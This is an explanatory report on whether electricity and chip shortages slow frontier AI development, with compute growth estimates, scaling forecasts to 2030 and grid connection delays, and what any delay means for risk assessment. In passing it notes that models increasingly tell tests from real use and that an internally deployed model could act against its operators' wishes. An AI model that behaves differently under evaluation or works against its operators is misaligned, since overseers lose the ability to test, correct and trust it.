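# Power and chip limits on AI, and the time they leave for risk assessment

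## How power, chips and time for risk assessment are connected

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on specialised computer chips and the electricity to run them, and supplies of both are slow to expand. Together these determine how much computing power, or compute, a developer can use to build its models and run them for customers. A shortage of either could hold back frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached so far. That might be useful, because it takes time to test a model for dangerous abilities and to write rules for it. But a power shortage may not slow AI development, and even if it does, people may not be able to use the extra time for this work.

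### What data centres do

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Operators pack the chips close together in racks so that they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The electricity comes from the public grid, from on-site generation (power plants at the data centre, usually burning natural gas), or from both.

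Training is the computation that produces a model. The model processes huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Recent frontier runs take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, states that pre-training, the first stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

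Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. One reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, a trillionth of a training run. A 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. The total is still large because OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, use far more compute than a chat does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and R&D.

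In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the training runs behind released models made up about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. A developer that runs short of chips can therefore serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments, and still train its next model on schedule.

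### What a gigawatt means

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to Quartz (2026), and about what the city of Seattle uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026, Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers.

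OpenAI's whole fleet stood at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts AI chips by their peak performance relative to Nvidia's H100. All the AI computing in the world draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Yet data centres of every kind consume only around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The world has plenty of electricity in total, but developers lack gigawatts where and when they need them.

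The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. The electricity prices and usage rates in its model imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total, so a developer could pay twice as much for electricity with little effect on its overall costs.

It is harder to save time by spending more money. The lead time, from the decision to build to use, is three to five years for a chip factory and under two years for the largest data centres. Time to power, the wait between choosing a site and having electricity there, depends on the local grid and on whether the developer is willing to generate its own electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

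### From a shortage to usable time

The argument that shortages of power or chips will help with safety has four steps, any of which can fail. First, a scarce input slows the growth of compute. Second, slower growth delays new capabilities or their release. Third, the delay leaves time before anyone has to deal with those capabilities. Fourth, somebody uses that time to find and reduce the risks.

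A scarce input slows compute growth only if it is the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would not help. If a developer has chips waiting for a grid connection, power is the binding constraint and extra chips would not help. A faster grid connection would not help a developer that already has power but lacks chips. A long queue for grid connections is therefore weak evidence that power is slowing AI, unless the chips are there to use it.

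Capabilities depend on algorithmic progress as well as compute. Such progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, shortens the delay that a compute shortage causes. In an invented example, a future model would need 16 times today's compute with today's methods. It would arrive in two years if compute grew fourfold a year and in four years if compute only doubled each year, so the slower growth would delay it by two years. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the central figure that Bengio and colleagues cite (studies are consistent with anything from two to six), the model would arrive after about 13 and a half months with fast compute growth and about 18 and a half with slow growth, a delay of five months.

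That calculation assumes algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, which may be wrong. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If having fewer chips slows discovery, the delay would be longer than five months.

A delay that gives more time for risk assessment now may also leave less time later. While something holds developers back, unused chips or methods can build up. This stock is called an overhang, and it allows a sudden advance once the obstacle is gone. For example, chips that sit idle for a year for lack of electricity can all be turned on when the power arrives.

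### Who would use the time

Risk assessment means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and judging whether its safeguards are adequate. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as labour market disruption.

Developers test their own models, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage risks. Outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR check some of this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with access much like an employee's, who look at how the company trains its models as well as at the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that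 they had started work by November.

Governments are the third kind of assessor. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency decides whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If they do, the government may ask the developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department has its own AI safety centre, CAISSI, whose staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources*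 (2026). In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

A delay does not automatically help any of these assessors. Testing has become less reliable because models can more often tell a test from real use, and an extra month of tests that a model can recognise may add little. Amodei now favours pacing (deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up), but he recalls that earlier proposals to slow down always raised the question of what anyone would do with the extra time.

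### Three delays that are easy to confuse

News that AI has been "delayed" can refer to three quite different events.

A developer may start or finish its next model later, either by choice or because it lacks compute. Anthropic chose to move the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security and on how reliably its models behave as intended (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*; Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027 because of American restrictions on computing resources outside China (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI*). Delaying a model postpones every risk that depends on its new abilities, including the risks inside the company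 that builds it, but does not reduce the risks from models already in use.

A developer may also finish a model but withhold it from the public, or release only a restricted version. In August 2026, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, an item on a Chinese financial news site, reported such a claim by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel said that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and still not released it, and that developers were meanwhile using their newest models internally to improve the next ones. He attributed the delay to politics, not chips. Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders who would use it to write malware or plan an attack. It does much less to reduce the risks of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Thieves can still steal the model,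 and it can still act against its operators' wishes or speed up work on its successor.

The remaining case is a model that is public but spreads slowly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and within days stopped taking new subscriptions, because demand had nearly exhausted its chips (Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Slow spread postpones risks that come from mass use, such as the rapid loss of jobs in one occupation, but it barely delays a risk that needs only one user. Moonshot's existing subscribers kept their access, and the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by July 27, so that others could run it on their own hardware. Factors other than chips also slow adoption. Hospitals often take three to five years to adopt a diagnostic system that already works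 in research, because of approvals and training rather than a chip shortage.

### Two views of the limits

On one view, physical limits give society time to prepare. Chip factories and grid connections take years, and these limits apply without negotiation or enforcement, even to developers who would never sign a voluntary agreement. Large data centres are also hard to hide because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, so governments can anticipate growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In the paper's model, compute also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper finds that AI would reach an 80% success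 rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model assumes there will be no runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware, so anyone who thinks such a runaway is likely will not accept the seven-year estimate.

The opposing view is that power and chip limits slow AI development too little to leave much time for risk assessment, or that they delay public release but not internal use. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share, even if the total grows slowly. Software also lets developers do more with the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. In *Measuring AI Ability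 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", with better algorithms making up part of the loss and automated AI research speeding growth up. Bengio and colleagues think electricity is unlikely to stop the scaling of training before 2030. A developer short of chips can also limit its customers' use before its researchers' use, so the public would wait for models that the developer already uses, while the risks of internal deployment would not be delayed.

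Both views could be correct about different delays. A shortage might keep a popular model from millions of users for months and leave the next one on schedule. To judge how much time the limits give, one has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. How fast is compute growing, and has the growth slowed?
2. Is electricity the binding constraint on it?
3. If not, are chips?
4. How much later do new capabilities arrive when compute grows more slowly?
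5. What does a shortage of chips for serving users delay, and what does it leave on schedule?
6. Is the delay long enough for the risk assessment that has to fit into it?
7. Should governments rely on physical limits, or set limits by law?

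## Measuring how fast computing power is growing

The growth rate of compute depends on which compute is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. These figures can both be right because they measure different things, but comparing last year's figure for training runs with this year's figure for chip sales would wrongly suggest that growth had slowed.

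Four series are in common use. Nearly all the public estimates come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods could affect several of them.

| Series | Latest figure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | About 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025 | 2.5-fold in quarterly sales, since 2024 | 9 months |
| One developer's total (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, December 2025 | About 4-fold, 2023 to 2025 | 6 months |
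| Largest single site (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, November 2026 | 3.3-fold, since August 2024 | 7 months |
| Largest known training run (Grok 4) | 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 2025 | 5-fold, since 2020 | 5 months |

The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log *g*, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. It is about nine months for 2.5-fold growth (12 × 0.693 / 0.916) and under five months for sixfold growth. Doubling times make delays easier to work out. A model that needs 16 times today's compute is four doublings away, or three years at nine months each.

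### Chip sales

Chip sales are the broadest measure, because every developer depends on chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' figures and media reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It converts them to H100-equivalents, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Real performance can differ from the published specifications used for this conversion, and most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of two.

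The 2.5-fold figure is a finding from October 2026. In 2023, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Growth has slowed since then, but the boom makes 2023 a poor baseline. It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Six days after that finding, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips had doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. This is some evidence against a general slowdown, though it covers only one supplier and one quarter's growth.

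The 2.5 combines growth in spending with growth in performance per dollar. Nvidia's AI sales and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies have both been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. That 49% is an average of uneven growth. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A few slow quarters may therefore mean only that buyers are waiting for the next generation of chips.

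Another mistake is to confuse the computing power added each year with the total installed. Suppose the world buys 100 units of computing power in one year, 250 in the next and 625 in the third. Sales grow 2.5-fold each year, but the total grows 3.5-fold, from 100 to 350, and then 2.8-fold, to 975. If sales then stayed at 625 a year, the total would still rise by 64% in the fourth year.

The real figures follow this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024, while the world's total tripled. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put growth in the total at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Part of the gap between that figure and the newer 2.5 arises because the first measures growth in the total and the second measures growth in additions, so the gap overstates the slowdown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field,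 gives the same 3.3-fold rate for the computing power "behind these models", which a reader could easily take to mean training runs.

Chips take time to install, so sales overstate the computing power in use. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A widening gap between chips sold and chips in operation would suggest that buyers lacked sites with power for them.

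### One developer's total

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is about threefold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that its compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about fourfold a year, or 17-fold in two years. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so growth in gigawatts, the unit that companies like to announce, understates growth in compute.

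More recent evidence comes from spending. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Converting these dollars into chips at a fixed price would be unreliable, because both companies rent most of their compute and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

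OpenAI and Anthropic can't increase their compute faster than the world total forever. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world total. For the two to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

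OpenAI's plans may show an early sign of slower growth. The company internally forecasts power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year rather than threefold.

### The largest site

Outsiders can check growth in the largest single site more easily than the other series, because satellite images and building permits reveal construction long before the chips arrive. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, an estimate based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

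Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), holds the current record. The largest site by computing capacity may not be the largest by power, because some sites have more energy-efficient chips.

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so this series will be nearly flat for about a year. That would not necessarily mean builders have hit a limit, because two sites with more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 are due by January 2028, QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion two months later. If the 3.3-fold trend continued, the record in January 2028 would be about 5 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million would be three or four months behind the trend, assuming the site opens on time.

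### The largest training run

The training-run series is the most directly tied to what the next model can do, but it is the worst documented. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The fivefold trend (90% confidence interval: four to six) starts in 2020, but data on the leading companies' models are thin after early 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. If the trend has held, the largest run should now be near 5×10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4, but no developer has disclosed a run of that size.

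The computing power used in training runs grew faster than chip sales partly because developers let the runs last longer. Their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Without that increase, the computing power used would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. On current trends, the largest runs will last a full year by around 2029, with a confidence interval of 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs make little sense, because developers would be stuck with old methods while their competitors started new runs with better ones.

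A developer may also use additional chips for something other than a larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find out which training recipes work before committing to a long run. So the largest run could stay the same size for a year while total compute quadrupled.

Chip sales are the best place to start when judging whether a shortage is slowing AI, followed by the leading developers' total computing power. The largest site is an early sign of what builders expect to finish, and training runs are useful mainly for judging the size of the next model. Any comparison should stay within one series and one unit, and cover more than one chip generation. On that basis, worldwide growth has slowed since 2023 but has not clearly slowed since 2024. At the last count, the leading developers'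 computing power was still growing faster than the world's.

### A forecast to check: scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four possible constraints, its researchers projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run this would allow. They assumed runs would last two to nine months.

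| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and sound) | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
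| Latency | No supply as such: a minimum time for each step | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because its steps must run one after another. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less. A larger model therefore needs more steps, and each takes time no matter how many chips are used.

The study concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power was most likely to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

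The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

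They then estimated how much power one developer could get. American data centres of all kinds could draw about 40 GW at the time, which would grow to 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW, spread over several sites.

More than two years later, several of these assumptions look cautious. Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site reached 1 GW, the bottom of the study's range for a single campus, about four years early. In the study's central path, the largest company would have about 10 GW in 2030, but OpenAI now forecasts at least that much for 2027. The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would approach 2 billion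 by the end of 2030, and a tenth of that would be twice the study's estimate. However, this calculation assumes that rapid growth continues, which is the point in question. Money has been less of an obstacle than it might have been, since AI capital spending is already nearing $1 trillion a year.

Other assumptions are weaker or untested. One of the study's examples reaches 2×10²⁹ FLOP on a 5 GW campus only with a training run of over 300 days, longer than the nine months the study allows elsewhere. The data and latency limits begin at training runs more than 100 times the size of Grok 4's, so no known run has come near them.

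The forecast also leaves some room for slower growth. Starting from Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run needs to grow only threefold a year to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it would reach that level about a year later.

In a later forecast, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, expect the largest training run in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW, a range that includes the 6 GW from the 2024 study. Even 4 GW is twice what OpenAI's whole fleet could draw at the end of 2025. These forecasts are about whether the power can be found, as is the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that electricity is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. Growth could still be slower than developers would like.

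### The argument from lead times

A 2025 essay from Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow. Investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once when returns are so uncertain, so they pay for one expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute require things that take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
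|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time rises by four to five years. The essay rounds this to one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. It uses the example of OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth by around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

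A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion. At 2.2-fold annual growth, that increase takes 5.3 years, which from mid-2025 gives the first date, late 2030. The second date, 2035, is harder to confirm. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year for each step would move the date only to 2032. The delays have to accumulate to reach 2035, and the essay says they do, but it doesn't show the calculation. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds, each multiplying its compute by 2.2, and waits for the results of one round before it pays for the next. The first round takes about a year. Each later round takes about four months longer than the one before, because 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold step. A trillion dollars is a little over five rounds away, and those rounds take about ten years in total, ending in 2035.

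The starting figures are less reliable than the arithmetic. The growth factor of 2.2 comes from OpenAI's yearly spending, which rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion, but the essay applies it to the value of everything OpenAI uses, which may grow at a different rate. Growth in dollars also understates growth in compute, because a dollar buys more compute each year.

The paper gives several reasons its estimate could be wrong. Investors might learn to predict returns from tests of a model, without waiting for it to earn money. Builders can sometimes beat the usual lead times, as xAI did with Colossus, or apply for permits before they have funding. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might one day speed up construction. The paper presents the direction of the effect with confidence, but its size with much less. According to the paper, lead times could plausibly grow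 by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year. At four months, the calculation above gives mid-2032 rather than 2035.

They also limited the claim to a developer's total compute. They wrote that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. There was room to do this, since final training runs used only a small part of OpenAI's research compute.

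The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's budget. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If growth were threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold, and each tenfold increase added the full extra year, the trillion-dollar date would be late 2032. The industry as a whole is spending far more than $300 billion, the level at which new chip factories are needed according to the table, and its purchases of computing power are still growing 2.5-fold a year. That suggests suppliers and investors don't always wait for one expansion to pay off before they start the next.

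## Finding out whether electricity is the limit

A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a grid connection often takes longer. The important measure is how long the finished building and its chips have to wait for power. Developers will pay a lot to shorten that wait by generating their own power or building somewhere else.

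### How a large site gets a grid connection

A developer that wants 100 megawatts or more from the grid goes through five stages. Good public figures for each stage exist only for American power plants, which go through a similar process. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects most of the times below.

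1. Request. The developer tells the utility how much power it wants, where, and by when. Filing is quick, but most grids handle requests in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind one that will never go ahead.
2. Study. Engineers model how the new site would change the flow of power and which lines or substations it would overload. In 2024 the median power plant above 20 megawatts waited 30 months for approval.
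3. Upgrades. The utility strengthens the lines and substations that the study identified, which can require land and permits. Power plants took a median of 35 months to get from approval to operation, up from 11 months in 2007.
4. Equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, now take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five. Before the pandemic they took one. Manufacturers build each to order and lack skilled workers. A utility can save time by ordering early, but it then risks paying for equipment that nobody uses, so utilities are asking developers for more money in advance.
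5. Energising. The utility switches the site on, and the operator adds computers in steps. A 100-megawatt site takes about a year to go from first operation to full capacity.

The second and third stages together take more than five years, and the fourth runs alongside them. That roughly matches American power projects that opened in 2025, which took a median of five years from request to operation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). In 2005 the median was under 20 months (Gillett, 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*).

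Data centres often wait less than power plants do, but it depends heavily on the place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list these waits, mostly from International Energy Agency (IEA) figures:

| Place | Wait for a new data centre's grid connection |
|---|---|
| United States as a whole | 1 to 3 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Italy, Malaysia | Under 3 years |
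| United Kingdom | 5 to 7 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |

Construction times look much shorter than this. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. Epoch AI measures the time from the first land clearing shown in satellite images or permits to the first sign of operation, and then the time from first operation to one gigawatt. When it can't observe the first operation directly, it assumes operation began 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing.

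Construction times are a good guide to how fast a developer can move once it has power. They don't reliably indicate how long it takes to get power, because they exclude any wait before construction began and cover only sites that went ahead. A company that spent three years in a queue and then built in 13 months would count as a fast builder.

### Too few power plants, or too few wires

A grid may be unable to supply a new site because it has too few power plants to meet demand at the busiest hours, or because it has enough plants but lacks the lines, substations and transformers to carry their output there.

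A shortage of power plants and a shortage of grid capacity need different remedies. A new gas plant does not help a data centre on the other side of an overloaded line, and a new transformer is useless if there is no spare power to send through it. Prices help to tell the two shortages apart. When there are too few power plants, wholesale prices rise across a whole region at busy hours, whereas a full line raises them mostly on one side. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell estimate data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. The increases were uneven across the grids they studied, which suggests that local bottlenecks are at least part of the problem.

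Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is connecting them. The long waits for studies and transformers fit that view, but the supply may not remain sufficient. In its 2025 assessment, the grid watchdog NERC expected North America's summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69% more growth than it had forecast a year earlier. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, attributes about half of demand growth to data centres and the rest to sources such as electric vehicles, heating and factories. Utilities built little during 25 years of flat demand, and Gramlich thinks they got out of practice.

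China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly make. A power shortage in Virginia therefore slows developers who rely on data centers there without slowing developers in China.

### What the growth figures can show

The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026. It projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This is about double the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025, and equals an average of 114 gigawatts. An earlier IEA projection, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, was 950 terawatt-hours.

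A doubling in five years is slow compared with the growth of compute. AI data centres are growing faster than the rest. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows their electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030, or growing about 25% a year. OpenAI's figures from 2023 to 2025 imply that its compute per watt rose by about 34% a year. If the whole industry matched that, AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.34), whereas it grew threefold in 2025.

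So either compute growth is about to slow sharply or the IEA's projection is too low. Even if the projection is right, electricity may not be the cause of the slowdown. Kauf's list of bottlenecks includes memory chips and advanced packaging (the final assembly of AI chips) alongside gas turbines, transformers and grid connections.

Howden, an insurance broker, calculates that power to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth takes up about one more percentage point of capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would take about 11% of capacity by 2030.

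That would still strain the grid, since other users also want new capacity. Howden estimates that to keep their share at 5%, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources by 2030, and it considers this unlikely.

The 19% is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It would mean a 77-fold increase in 25 years, yet Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that American data centres' consumption was flat in the 2010s. Howden may be measuring something other than consumption.

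### Why announced gigawatts overstate what gets built

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts the data-centre projects that developers have disclosed in the United States. The total rose from 93 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 241 a year later. The American Public Power Association reports that Wood Mackenzie's count for the first quarter of 2026 was 331 gigawatts. Only about 40% of that, or some 130 gigawatts, was under active development.

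Developers added 36 gigawatts of new projects in that quarter, 19% less than in the quarter before. The fall may not be a sign of limits, because Wood Mackenzie revises its figures. It first put the previous quarter at 25 gigawatts, but a 19% fall to 36 implies that it later raised that number to about 44. The 36 may rise too. Meanwhile, the capacity under active development grew from about 80 to about 130 gigawatts, as established developers worked on the projects they already had.

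A signed agreement with a utility is better evidence that a data centre will be built than an announcement is, but it isn't proof. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* reports 195 gigawatts of capacity with signed construction or supply agreements, equal to 26% of US peak load in 2025. In Texas, 86% of the commitments to utilities are speculative or in early study. In PJM, the grid that includes northern Virginia, Wood Mackenzie has high confidence in just over a third of them.

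Incentives explain most of this. A place in the queue costs little compared with the value of getting power early, so a developer may apply in several places for one data centre, or apply before it has a customer. In Texas, requests from large users grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, though demand on the state's grid has never exceeded 85. Sites also draw less than their maximum. Newkirk and colleagues put the average power draw of a computer in a large training run at 70% to 80% of its rated power.

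Worldwide figures have the same weakness. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, and fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak (东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), reporting on the November outlook). More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, but that total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which would add supply.

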